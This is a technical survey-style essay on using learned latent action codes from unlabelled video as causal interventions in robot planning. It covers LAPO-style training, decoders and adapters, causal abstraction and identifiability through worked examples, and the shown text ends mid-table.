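# Using Learned Action Codes as Causal Interventions in Planning: What Must Be Validated First

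## Learned action codes and how planners use them

An action code, which most papers call a latent action, is a discrete symbol or short vector that a machine-learning model has learned to use to represent what an agent did between two observations, typically two frames of a video. The model learns these codes from footage with no record of the actions taken, such as which button a player pressed or which command a robot's motors received. This is useful because the internet has a great deal of such footage and very little video with action labels. A system with codes can also learn a world model over them, which predicts future observations from the past and a sequence of actions or codes. A planner can then use the world model to search over action sequences and pick the one with the best predicted result.

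Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. The planner tries its codes in the world model and picks code 5 because the predicted image then shows the cup on the shelf. Separate software turns code 5 into motor commands. The plan assumes that these commands will put the cup on the shelf, but the way code 5 was learned may not justify that assumption. During training, a network assigned code 5 to clips after receiving both their first and last frames. Those clips may all have shown a hand lifting something, or the camera may have tilted in a third of them. At planning time there is no last frame yet, so the planner sets the code itself and treats setting it as taking an action.

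### How a model learns the codes

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, gave the recipe that much later work varies. Their method, LAPO, trains two networks together, and the pair makes up a latent action model. The inverse model $g$ receives an observation $o$ and the next observation $o'$, and outputs a code $z = g(o, o')$. The forward model $f$ receives $o$ and the code, but never $o'$, and outputs a guess at the next observation. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the average squared error of that guess over $N$ transitions:

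$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| o'_i - f\big(o_i,\, g(o_i, o'_i)\big) \big\|^2$$

This loss alone can fall to zero without the models learning anything about actions, because the inverse model can copy the whole next frame into the code and the forward model can output that copy. The code therefore needs a limit on its capacity. Schmidt and Jiang used vector quantization, which replaces the inverse model's output with the nearest entry in a small table. With eight entries, a code carries at most three bits, while an uncompressed colour frame of 160 by 90 pixels takes about 346,000 bits. The forward model already has the current frame, so the code reduces prediction error most when it carries information missing from that frame. In a deterministic game, the only missing information is the player's action, which takes few bits to encode.

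Schmidt and Jiang hypothesized this and then examined the learned codes. In many of the 16 video games they trained on, the codes formed clusters that closely matched the true actions, even though training used no action labels.

However, the loss has no term for the agent, so any unpredictable change between two frames competes for the same few bits, whether a hand or the wind caused it. A code can also pass on other information about the next frame, which researchers call leakage. Schmidt and Jiang also report two other problems. A code represents the visible effect of an action, so if a button press takes a while to show on screen, the code is delayed too. The same true action can also get different codes in different places. In the game BigFish, each true action had four clusters.

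The best way to limit a code's capacity is unsettled. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares quantization with two limits on continuous codes, one that adds noise to them and one that pushes most of their entries towards zero. On uncurated internet video, the continuous codes could capture a man walking into the scene, while quantized codes produced something more like a blob. But *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that quantized codes gave the best robot policies when the robot's initial state was perturbed, with 52% success against 43% to 47% for the alternatives. The two papers measured different things, and a code can plausibly be too coarse to reproduce a person entering a video but still be robust for controlling a robot gripper.

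### From codes to policies

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, uses the term latent action policy learning for a three-stage method. The first stage trains the latent action model. In the second, the inverse model labels every transition in the video collection with a code, and a policy then learns to predict, from the current frame alone, the code for what the demonstrator did next. The third stage uses a small set of recordings with real action labels to turn the policy's codes into real actions. In the games Schmidt and Jiang used, fewer than 256 labelled transitions were enough to match a policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning for 4 million steps.

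Two systems from 2024 made the idea widely known. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained on 30,000 hours of platform-game video and used only eight codes. After training, they discarded the inverse model and let a person choose the code at each step, which turned the video model into a playable world. A new player has to learn what each code does by trying it, as with the buttons on an unfamiliar controller. In *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024) applied the three stages to robots, with a large vision-language model as the policy, and called the method LAPA. They also reused the forward model to generate imagined rollouts.

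The pipeline has changed fairly little since then. Bu and colleagues compared 41 design choices in 2026, and plain LAPO had the highest average success rate, 73%, of the seven modelling approaches they tried. *ELA* (November 2026) still has an inverse model, a forward model, a policy over codes and a decoder.

All of these uses are imitation, which requires less of the codes than planning does. An imitating policy outputs codes that would have been assigned to demonstrators' behaviour in similar states, so the translation into real actions only has to be accurate for those codes in those states. A planner chooses a code for its predicted consequences, and may well choose one that was never assigned to demonstrators' behaviour in that state. Good imitation results are therefore weak evidence that the same codes will work for planning.

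### How a planner searches

The planner starts from an encoded version of the current observation, $s_1$, and an encoded image of the goal, $s_g$. It looks for the sequence of $h$ codes whose predicted end state lies closest to the goal:

$$z^*_{1:h} = \arg\min_{z_{1:h}} \big\| F(s_1, z_{1:h}) - s_g \big\|_1$$

Here $F$ applies the forward model $h$ times, feeding each predicted state into the next step. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses the same formula, but with real commands instead of codes.

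Trying every sequence is impractical beyond a few steps, since eight codes over ten steps make about 1.07 billion sequences. Most planners in this literature instead use some form of the cross-entropy method. The planner draws several hundred sequences at random, predicts where each one leads, scores the predicted end states and keeps the best few. It then shifts its sampling towards those few and repeats the process until the samples converge. The robot carries out the first step or steps of the best sequence, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts over. Engineers call this loop model predictive control.

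Planning with learned action codes can work on real hardware. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, a robot arm given only one picture of the goal picked up a cup and put it in its place in 70% of trials. A planner with the same low-level world model but no hierarchy succeeded in 0%. To place a cup, the arm must first do things that make the scene look less like the goal picture, and a search that looks only a short way ahead gets stuck. The hierarchical planner avoided this by searching first over coarse "macro-actions", each of which summarizes a sequence of real commands in four numbers.

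Because the search keeps whichever sequences score best, it is likely to select one that the world model badly overrates. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, call planning fundamentally adversarial for this reason. They describe optimizers that find "wormholes", which are jumps between states that are possible in the model but not in the real environment.

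### Skills, and noise as an action

Macro-actions and skills are alternatives to codes for single transitions. A skill is a learned behaviour that lasts many steps, such as opening a drawer, and the planner chooses among skills.

Zhou and colleagues' system, ID-WM, instead uses a diffusion model at its upper level, which gradually turns random noise into a state that the agent could reach within a fixed number of steps. The sampling is deterministic, so a given current state and noise vector always yield the same future state. The planner can therefore select future states by choosing noise vectors, and it searches over sequences of five for a chain of subgoals that ends at the goal. A second world model, trained on real commands, then searches for the commands that reach each subgoal. Noise vectors far from the usual range can generate impossible jumps, so the planner penalizes any vector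 with an entry that exceeds a threshold.

In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block between random positions, ID-WM succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 21% for a single-level planner. With only images as input, the success rates were 26% and 0%.

In ID-WM, a noise vector selects a next state but not the commands for reaching it. This seems safe enough in Zhou and colleagues' test environments, where nothing moves except the agent and what it pushes. In a kitchen with people in it, a generator of likely next states would also produce states in which someone else has put the cup on the shelf, and a noise vector could select one of those. The lower level would then search for commands to produce an event that the robot's commands never produced in the data.

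### Decoders and adapters

Between the codes and the robot there has to be a translation, and it can run in either direction.

In the decoder design, the planner searches over codes, and a decoder $d$ turns the chosen code $z^*$ into a command. The planner predicts the outcome $f(s, z^*)$, but the actual outcome results from the command $d(s, z^*)$. Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *CLAW*. Its decoder finds the most similar code in a small set of labelled videos and returns the matching command. On six simulated tabletop tasks, the plans succeeded between 11% and 64% of the time. This kind of lookup always returns a command, even when the nearest labelled clip's code is very different from the one the planner chose. Ayalew and colleagues note a related limitation, that the model learns what transitions look like but not which ones the environment permits.

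*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) uses an even simpler decoder, a linear map from codes to robot commands. It then feeds the commands to a separate, frozen video generator and checks whether the generated robot moves as the original did. This tests the decoder against another model rather than a real arm, which could behave differently.

In the adapter design, the planner searches over real commands, and an adapter $e$ turns each candidate $a$ into a code before the world model runs. The prediction is $f(s, e(s, a))$, and the robot carries out $a$ itself. Garrido and colleagues used a small network as the adapter. It needed recent video as well as the command, because their codes described motion relative to the camera, so the same command had to map to different codes depending on where the camera stood. Given only commands, the network settled on a code for no movement.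 With both inputs, planning three steps ahead for a robot arm was about as accurate as with a world model trained on real commands throughout. *OneLA* (2026) also uses a small network to map a robot's native controls to codes. Garrido and colleagues (January 2026) left searching directly over codes to future work, as did *Olaf-World* (February 2026).

The designs fail differently. With an adapter, the planner considers only commands the robot can issue, but the adapter may assign a command the wrong code, which leads the model to predict the wrong result. With a decoder, the planner can choose codes that no command can bring about. For example, if a code mostly means "the camera tilts to the left" and the robot's camera is bolted to the wall, the planner can still choose that code, and the decoder will still return a command.

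### Prediction, intervention, counterfactual

The cup example depends on a distinction that statisticians and philosophers have studied for decades, which a simpler example about an umbrella can illustrate. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a commuter takes an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. In the rain, the commuter's shoes get wet 40% of the time with the umbrella and 90% of the time without it. On dry days, the shoes stay dry.

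A *prediction* gives the probability of $Y$ when we observe that $X = x$, written $P(Y \mid X = x)$. The commuter's shoes get wet on 32% of days with the umbrella and 4% of days without it, so seeing the commuter leave with an umbrella is evidence that the shoes will get wet.

An *intervention* sets $X$ to a value $x$, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The resulting distribution of $Y$ is written $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. If the commuter took the umbrella every day, the shoes would get wet on $0.3 \times 40\% = 12\%$ of days. If the commuter never took it, they would get wet on $0.3 \times 90\% = 27\%$ of days. So the umbrella helps, although the raw records suggest the reverse, because rain both leads the commuter to take the umbrella and makes the shoes wet. This is called confounding.

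A *counterfactual* concerns one particular past event. Suppose the commuter left the umbrella at home on Tuesday and the shoes got wet. Would they have stayed dry if the commuter had taken it? The notation is $P(Y_{x'} \mid X = x, Y = y)$, where $Y_{x'}$ is the outcome that $x'$ would have produced in that same event. The 12% does not answer this question, because the wet shoes are evidence that Tuesday was rainy, and perhaps that the rain was heavy. Counterfactuals require more information than interventions do, and the data often cannot settle them.

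The robot's planner needs the second kind of quantity, $P(o' \mid o, do(a))$, where $a$ is the command the motors will actually receive, but training on logged video supplies the first kind. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) argues that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention, not just how observations vary together. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports on a survey of about a hundred papers on robot models that predict and act. The survey found no metric for whether the imagined future and the executed movement are causally consistent.

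Action codes have a further problem. The inverse model computes the code from the outcome, so a code can predict an outcome without causing it. Suppose someone checks a commuter's shoes each evening and labels the day "code 5" if they are dry. The label predicts dry shoes perfectly, but writing "code 5" in the diary in the morning would not keep the shoes dry. A real action code is less extreme because its capacity is limited, but a low training loss alone cannot show how much less.

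### What data can settle

A quantity is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, up to a stated ambiguity. For action codes, the harmless ambiguity is relabelling. Swapping the names of codes 2 and 5 throughout and adjusting the forward model to match leaves the loss unchanged. Eight codes allow 40,320 such relabellings, and a few labelled examples of each code are enough to tell which one training produced.

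Lachapelle gives an example of a worse ambiguity, in which code 1 means "left" and code 2 means "right" in one state, but the meanings are swapped in another. The forward model receives the state as well as the code, so it can still predict perfectly, and the loss is the same as it would be if each code had one meaning in every state. A decoder that receives only the code will send the arm the wrong way in one of the two states.

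Even perfectly identified codes would settle only what the demonstrators did. What their actions caused is a separate matter, as the umbrella records show.

Before a planner treats setting a code as taking an action, several checks are needed, in order, because each depends on the ones before it. The first is for a rule specifying which real commands count as, say, code 5, since without one a claim that the model is right about code 5 is neither true nor false. The next checks are whether unlabelled video can determine the codes at all, and whether a code carries anything besides the action. Then comes whether the logged data are enough to work out what the action does. Only an experiment can settle some of these questions, by setting the code on the real system and comparing the result with the prediction. Even a code that passes can mislead a planner that searches for extremes, so the chosen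 plans also need to be compared with real outcomes. Claims about what another action would have done need still stronger assumptions. Any remaining uncertainty has to limit what the planner may do while it runs.

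## Defining which real actions count as setting a code

A world model's prediction about setting an action code can't be tested until someone specifies which real actions count as setting that code. Suppose a model predicts that setting code 5 will lift the cup. When an engineer tests this, the decoder issues its command, the arm rises, and the cup slips out of the gripper. The engineer concludes that the model was wrong. A colleague objects that code 5 stands for a proper lift and this one was fumbled, so nobody has set the code to 5 yet. They can't settle the disagreement by examining the model, because it contains only the code and the prediction that goes with it.

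*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented dialogue. Sofia believes that a quantity A causes another quantity B. She predicts that if Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B always 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. Eventually he finds an action that fixes B at 5 and leaves A alone, and Sofia announces that her model was right. But she ended up testing the claim that A keeps its distribution whenever Omar fixes B without changing A's distribution, which is true whichever quantity causes the other.

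### Connecting a model to the world

Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish four things. *Actions* in the world each produce a distribution of raw measurements, such as pixels. A *representation* summarizes those measurements in a few variables. A *causal model* relates the variables to one another. It has one distribution without intervention and yields another for each intervention, which replaces the mechanism behind the targeted variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. An *interpretation* maps each real action to the interventions it counts as, if any.

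For action codes, the actions are the commands a robot's motors carry out. The representation consists of the encoded frames and the code, and the forward model serves as the causal model. The interpretation is easy to leave out because "set the code to 5" sounds as if it already includes one.

With all four in place, it is possible to define what it means for a model to be right about interventions. Write $\mathrm{Int}(a)$ for the interventions that action $a$ counts as, $P_a(Z)$ for the distribution of the variables that $a$ really produces, and $P_M(Z \mid d)$ for the distribution that the model predicts under intervention $d$. The model is *interventionally valid* under the interpretation if, for every action and every intervention,

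$$d \in \mathrm{Int}(a) \;\Rightarrow\; P_a(Z) = P_M(Z \mid d)$$

A failed prediction refutes the combination of model and interpretation, but does not show which of them is at fault. This matters less to a planner than to a scientist, because the planner relies on the combination. An interpretation under which no real action counts as setting code 5 is useless, because every prediction about code 5 is then valid by default. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that identifying the model from data does not ensure validity.

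### The circular interpretation

If a real action counts as an intervention exactly when it meets the mathematical definition, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the passively recorded data. The definition requires the action to replace the mechanism of the variable being set, leave the other mechanisms alone and create no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues show that an action then counts as intervention $d$ if and only if it produces the distribution that the model predicts for $d$. Every model that fits the recorded data is therefore valid, whichever way its causal arrows point.

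Validators can easily adopt something close to this rule by accident when they use action codes, because the inverse model labels a clip after receiving its last frame. Suppose the decoder issues its command for code 5 in 100 trials, and the cup rises in 60 and slips in 40. To check that the robot performed code 5, the validator runs the recordings through the inverse model, which assigns code 5 to the 60 lifts and some other code to the 40 slips. If the validator discards the 40 slips as failed attempts to set the code, the forward model's prediction of a lift looks almost perfect, and it would have looked just as good if 90 cups had slipped. If the validator counts every trial in which the decoder issued the command, the prediction is correct 60% of the time.

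### Why sensible requirements lead back to the circle

A more careful list of requirements might be expected to produce a better rule. Jørgensen and colleagues consider five, all of which sound reasonable:

- An action that counts as setting a variable really gives the variable the intended value or distribution.
- An action that produces exactly what the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
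- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
- An action that creates dependencies which the model's causal graph rules out does not count as any intervention.

They then prove that any rule meeting the last four is the circular rule, at least for actions that have some observable effect. If an action counts as intervention $d$, it creates no forbidden dependencies, so some intervention $b$ in the model reproduces its results exactly. When $b$ is added to the list of interventions, the action must count as $b$, because its results match the prediction for $b$. It must also still count as $d$, because lengthening the list changes nothing. But an action cannot count as two interventions with different predictions, so the prediction for $d$ must also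 match what really happened. An action therefore counts as $d$ only if the prediction for $d$ comes true.

A refutable model requires giving up one of the four requirements. Letting the rule depend on the list of interventions works formally, but Jørgensen and colleagues do not expect it to be useful. Allowing new dependencies does not help if the model's graph connects every pair of variables, because such models remain irrefutable. A planner's model typically has this form, since the starting state influences both the choice of code and the outcome, and the code also influences the outcome. For action codes, this leaves two options: drop the requirement that matching results are enough, or drop the requirement that each action has only one reading.

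### Three ways out

One option is to accept only *perfect* interventions, which set a variable independently of whatever normally influences it. An action then counts as setting the variable if it gives the variable the right distribution and the downstream variables still depend on it. If the downstream variables behave differently from the prediction, the model is wrong. Without this restriction, a modeller could explain away any surprising result by supposing that the action also altered some downstream mechanism.

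The *single-variable* interpretation is stricter. An action counts as setting a variable if it changes that variable in the intended way, even if it also changes other things. Omar's attempt that left B at 5 and A at 1 would count as setting B to 5, and Sofia's model would fail. Its drawback is that very few models pass when the set of possible actions is large, because some action will nearly always change two things at once.

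The *simplest-action* interpretation lies between this and the circular rule. It keeps only the least complex of the actions that count under the single-variable rule. Jørgensen and colleagues motivate it with an imagined study of how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week affects the heart. If the volunteers also start a rigorous exercise routine to compensate, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking. Smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to take up smoking, so it does not count. The measure of complexity has to come from outside the model. If complexity just means the number of model variables an action changes, the definition becomes circular again.

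### Two ways to raise cholesterol

The classic example of an ambiguous setting comes from the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines, who asked how total cholesterol affects heart disease. Jørgensen and colleagues work through it using simple numbers. LDL and HDL, the two kinds of cholesterol, are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Heart disease is a score equal to $2 \times \text{LDL} - \text{HDL}$ plus random noise, so LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Total cholesterol is LDL plus HDL.

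An analyst who records only the total and the heart disease score will find that they rise together. Their covariance is $2 - 1 = 1$ and the variance of the total is 2, so the best-fitting line has a slope of $1/2$. The analyst's model, in which total cholesterol causes heart disease, fits the passive data perfectly. It predicts an average score of 0.5 if someone raises average total cholesterol to 1. What really happens depends on how they raise it:

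| Action | Total cholesterol | Heart disease, predicted | Heart disease, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Raise both by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raise LDL by 10, lower HDL by 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 29 |

Under the perfect interpretation, raising LDL counts as raising total cholesterol, so this one experiment refutes the model, even if the experimenter does not know that the total has two components. Under the circular interpretation, the only action in the table that counts is raising both components by 0.5, so the model is not refuted.

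Reversing the arrow does not help. A model in which heart disease causes total cholesterol predicts a total of $1/6$ when someone raises the heart disease score to 1. Raising LDL by 0.5 brings the score to 1, but the total becomes 0.5. Under the single-variable interpretation, neither direction gives a valid model of these two variables, and more data of the same kind would not produce one, because the problem is the choice of total cholesterol as a variable.

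A planner using such a model could cause harm. To reduce heart disease by 0.5, it would choose to lower total cholesterol by 1, but if the available drug did this by lowering HDL, heart disease would go up by 1.

### Going left

A second example shows how much can depend on which action is simplest. A person chooses among six positions, with 1, 2 and 3 on the left and 4, 5 and 6 on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward of +1, and the others give −1. If the person chooses at random, going left earns +1 two-thirds of the time and going right one-third. A model that contains only the side and the reward therefore predicts a two-thirds chance of +1 after "go left".

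Someone who always goes to position 1 goes left and always earns +1. Under the single-variable interpretation, this counts as setting the side to left, so it refutes the model. Under the simplest-action interpretation, whether the model's prediction is correct depends on the measure of complexity. If an action is simpler the less it specifies about the final position, the simplest way to go left is to choose among the three left positions with equal probability, and the prediction is correct. If complexity is the number of steps, the simplest way is always to go to position 2, which takes two steps, while positions 1 and 3 take three. Position 2 always earns −1, so the prediction is wrong.

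Both measures have counterparts in robotics. Human demonstrators vary in how they act, which resembles choosing evenly among the positions. A motor controller that minimizes distance or energy resembles the measure that counts steps. A forward model trained on the demonstrators can therefore predict the effect of going left correctly for them but incorrectly for the robot.

### When one code covers several commands

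Suppose people in the training videos lifted cups with a firm grip 70% of the time and a light grip 30% of the time. The two grips look the same on camera, so the inverse model assigns code 5 to both. With a firm grip the cup stays in the hand 95% of the time, and with a light grip 40% of the time. If people chose their grip without regard to the cup, the forward model learns the average for code 5:

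$$0.7 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 78.5\%$$

This accurately describes the videos, but neither grip has a 78.5% success rate. If the decoder always issues the light grip, the robot will keep hold of the cup 40% of the time. The lookup decoder in *CLAW* would always issue the same grip rather than reproduce the demonstrators' mixture.

Setting a code means different things in the two designs for connecting codes to commands. With a decoder, setting code 5 in a given state can mean issuing the one command that the decoder returns. This removes the ambiguity but does not correct the prediction, which still describes the demonstrators' mixture. With an adapter, issuing any command that maps to code 5 counts as setting it. The planner can pick any of these commands, and the world model predicts the same result for all of them because it receives only the code. An adapter therefore needs a stronger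 guarantee that covers each command.

### Intervening and summarizing in either order

*Causal abstraction* is the study of when a coarse causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. Its central condition is that intervening on the detailed system and then summarizing the outcome must give the same result as summarizing the intervention and then predicting the outcome with the coarse model. For a robot, checking this condition means issuing the firm-grip command, encoding the resulting picture, and comparing the encoding with the forward model's prediction for code 5.

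Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, made the condition precise under the name *exact transformation*. Let $\tau$ be the map from detailed states to coarse ones, and let $\omega$ be the map from detailed interventions to coarse ones. For every allowed detailed intervention $x$,

$$\tau\big(P_L(\,\cdot \mid do(x))\big) = P_H\big(\,\cdot \mid do(\omega(x))\big)$$

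where $P_L$ belongs to the detailed model and $P_H$ to the coarse one. Total cholesterol fails the test. Raising LDL and raising HDL are the same coarse intervention, so the right-hand side is the same for both, but the left-hand sides differ.

Whether a coarse model is an exact summary depends on which interventions are allowed. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a campaign that can run two advertisements to influence 99 voters. A coarse model replaces the individual voters with three groups of 33, each made up of voters who respond to the advertisements in the same way. This summary is exact if the campaign can only choose which advertisements to run. If someone could also change voter 3's vote directly, it would not be clear what that corresponds to in the coarse model. Similarly, a code that summarizes one decoder's commands well may be a poor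 summary of everything the motors can do.

Beckers and Halpern also argue that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive, partly because some choices of probability distribution can hide important differences. For example, a validator who tested only very light cups might find that both grips always worked and conclude that grouping them under one code was harmless.

Few coarse models are exact, so Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, allow for error. In their basic version, a coarse model is acceptable if its prediction is never further than $\alpha$ from the summarized result:

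$$\max_{x,\,u}\; \mathrm{dist}\big(\tau(M_L(u, x)),\; M_H(u', \omega(x))\big) \le \alpha$$

Here $M_L(u,x)$ is the detailed state that follows intervention $x$ in circumstances $u$, $M_H$ gives the coarse model's prediction, and $u'$ is the coarse description of the circumstances. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 recovers an exact condition. For success rates, the error for code 5 is 16.5 percentage points with the firm grip and 38.5 with the light grip, so the worst-case error is 38.5 points. For cholesterol, the worst-case error has no limit, since someone could raise LDL by any amount and lower HDL to compensate.

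The worst case can be too pessimistic. Beckers and colleagues point out that people who set a room to 70°F do not worry that the heater will superheat one corner and freeze the rest to reach that average, because they know it has a fan. Their definition can include this knowledge as an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. In a robot, the decoder determines this distribution, and engineers can inspect it. If the decoder always issues the firm grip, the relevant error is 16.5 points. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel under this definition, so a decoder that copied the demonstrators' mixture of grips would have an average error of 23.1 points even though its overall success rate would match the prediction exactly.

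A coarse model can also meet the condition for some questions and fail it for others. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a drug that patients take in two doses. The coarse model has one variable for whether a patient took both, and leaves out wealth. It reproduces every statistic about patients who chose for themselves, including an 85.3% recovery rate among those who took both doses. But if doctors made everyone take both, 50% would recover. Wealthier patients were more likely to take both doses, and the drug helped only them, so wealth confounds the comparison as rain did in the umbrella example.

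A latent action model trained on unlabelled video learns only from passively recorded data. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) explain that someone with only such data cannot use the condition to guide learning, and that a summary that fits the data perfectly may still be wrong.

Comparing a coarse model with a detailed one also leaves open the earlier question of what counts as an intervention in the detailed model. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that answering it with a still more detailed model leads to an infinite regress. They allow an exception for artificial neural networks, where nobody disputes what it means to set a neuron's activation. For a robot, the regress can similarly stop at the controller log, which records the numbers the software sent to the motors. It could not stop at "grip the cup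 firmly", because people could disagree about whether that had happened.

Vector codes raise a further difficulty. In an example from the same paper, a detailed model has one variable, a number from 1 to 4, and the coarse model represents it as two binary digits that behave like independent coin flips. The coarse model passes a strict test of abstraction, but setting the number to 1 makes both digits 0. Under the single-variable interpretation, this counts as setting the second digit to 0, and the coarse model wrongly predicts that the first digit will still be random. A planner that adjusts one entry of a code vector can make the same error if no command changes that entry alone.

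### Do coarse variables ever meet the condition?

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, doubt that the coarse variables people discuss in real life usually meet even a weak consistency condition. One of their examples is reducing the traffic on a road. A strict speed limit sends drivers onto other roads, while better public transport does not, so "reducing the traffic" has no single effect on nearby roads.

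They also show that even the direction of causation can depend on the available actions. Suppose $X_1$ causes $Y_1$, while $Y_2$ causes $X_2$. Let $\bar X$ be the average of the two $X$s and $\bar Y$ the average of the two $Y$s. Someone who can act only on $X_1$ and $Y_1$ will find that $\bar X$ influences $\bar Y$, while someone who can act only on $X_2$ and $Y_2$ will find that $\bar Y$ influences $\bar X$, and both will be right about the effects of their own actions.

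In some cases, however, every way of setting a variable to a given value has the same effect. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) studies a linear process in which one time series influences another. For a given weighted sum of the outcome series, it derives a matching weighted sum of the driving series. Setting that matching sum has the same effect however the intervention is spread over individual time steps. The cholesterol example can be solved similarly by replacing total cholesterol with $2 \times \text{LDL} - \text{HDL}$, since any way of raising this combination by 1 raises heart disease by 1.

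The right summary depends on the outcome of interest, so someone studying a different disease would need different weights. A latent action model groups transitions by how well the groups help to predict the next frame, so two grips that look alike get the same code even if one drops the cup a second later. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that most definitions of abstraction fail when a summary pools interventions with different effects, and they propose "projected abstractions" to cover that case. Projected abstractions make the pooled intervention well defined, but the pooled commands can still have different effects.

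Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose starting with a set of elementary actions and defining the causal structure so that each action changes only one mechanism. They also mention what they call a "cheap" solution. For a box with knobs on the outside and a complicated mechanism inside, one can declare that the knobs are the only things anyone can set, and study only what turning them does. They object that this gives up on a causal understanding of the mechanism. That loss is small for a planner, because a planner needs to know what the robot's commands will do, and the commands correspond to the knobs. This solution is therefore a good starting point for a written rule.

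### Writing the rule down

A validator can make "set the code to 5" testable by writing a specification before any trial takes place. It needs to cover the decoder, the states in which the claim applies, how long the action lasts, which outcomes to measure and how much error is tolerable. For the cup-lifting robot, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry for code 5 |
|---|---|
| Decoder | Frozen version 3. It closes the gripper to a force of 15 newtons, then raises it 10 cm at 5 cm per second. |
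| Trials that count | Every trial in which the controller log shows that the software sent this command, whatever happened next. |
| States | An upright, empty cup of 150 to 300 grams, within 2 cm of the gripper's centre. Camera in its calibrated position, no people within reach. |
| Duration | 4 seconds: 1 to close, 2 to raise and 1 to hold. |
| Outcomes | Whether the cup is still in the gripper, its height, and whether any other object has moved, all from sensors that the world model does not use. |
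| Tolerated error | At most 5 percentage points on the chance of holding the cup and 1 cm on its average height, for light and heavy cups separately. |

The entry specifying which trials count keeps the test from being circular because it depends on the log, not the outcome. An interrupted trial must count as a failure if the operator pressed the emergency stop because the cup was slipping. The entry also defines the code variable as the value the planner sent, not the label the inverse model gives the recording afterwards. If the variable were that label, a trial in which the cup slipped might not meet the basic requirement that setting a variable gives it the intended value.

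The states and the duration limit the claim to something a laboratory can check. A wider range of cups would make the code more useful but the specification harder to meet. The duration matters because a light grip may look good after 2 seconds and fail after 4. Measuring whether other objects have moved detects a command that lifts the cup but knocks over a glass. A model that represents only the cup would count that command as a success.

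If the tolerance has to hold separately for light and heavy cups, good results with one can't hide bad results with the other. With an adapter instead of a decoder, the specification would list the range of commands that map to code 5, and the tolerance would have to hold for each kind of command in that range.

Such a specification applies to one version of the decoder. If an engineer retrains the decoder so that it closes the gripper to 8 newtons, "set the code to 5" refers to a different action, and the robot has to repeat the trials.

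## When unlabelled data can identify the actions

A written rule for "set the code to 5" is useful only if training has produced a code 5 that stands for an action. Unlabelled video often fits several explanations equally well. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a television whose channel changes from time to time. The television may be broken, or someone off screen may have the remote control, and more video of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

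*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) compares identifying actions from video to inverting the function $f(u) = u^2$, where an output of 1 could have come from 1 or from −1. Video is ambiguous in a similar way because different physical changes can look the same on camera, and different actions can produce the same physical change if something else in the scene also differs. For example, a cup may slide because the arm pushed it or because the table tilted.

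Identifiability theorems state extra assumptions that rule out wrong explanations of the data. Anyone validating the codes needs to know these assumptions, because if one fails, the codes can be wrong even when the training loss is perfect.

### What the codes should satisfy

Lachapelle proved that, under certain conditions, a latent action model trained on unlabelled video recovers the true actions. In his setting, a demonstrator sees observation $x$ and picks one of $k$ actions, with probabilities that may depend on $x$. The next observation is $x' = g(x, a)$, so the same action from the same observation always has the same result. The model has a finite number of codes, at least $k$.

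Since $x'$ depends only on $x$ and $a$, Lachapelle asks which code each pair of state and action receives, and he wants three things:

- **Determinism.** The state and the action together fix the code, so there is a function $v(x, a)$ that gives it.
- **Disentanglement.** An action has the same code in every state, so $v(x, a) = v(a)$.
- **Informativeness.** Different actions have different codes.

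Codes that satisfy all three differ from the true actions only in name. The decoder can then be a lookup table with one entry per action, which takes very few labelled clips to fill in. If the mapping from codes to actions depends on the state, the decoder has to learn that dependence, which Lachapelle expects to take more labelled data.

### Four assumptions and what each one buys

Lachapelle's inverse model outputs a probability for each code. His training objective is the usual reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the entropy of those probabilities. The entropy is zero when one code gets all the probability, and about 0.69 when two codes get half each. Both networks must be continuous, meaning that small changes in their observations cause only small changes in their output.

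He then makes four assumptions about the data:

- **Continuity.** For each action, a small change in the state causes only a small change in the next observation.
- **Distinct effects.** In every state, different actions lead to different next observations.
- **Connected use.** For each action, the states in which demonstrators take it form a single piece with no gaps.
- **Overlapping use.** For every pair of actions, the sets of states in which demonstrators take them have at least one state in common.

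| Assumptions | What they guarantee |
|---|---|
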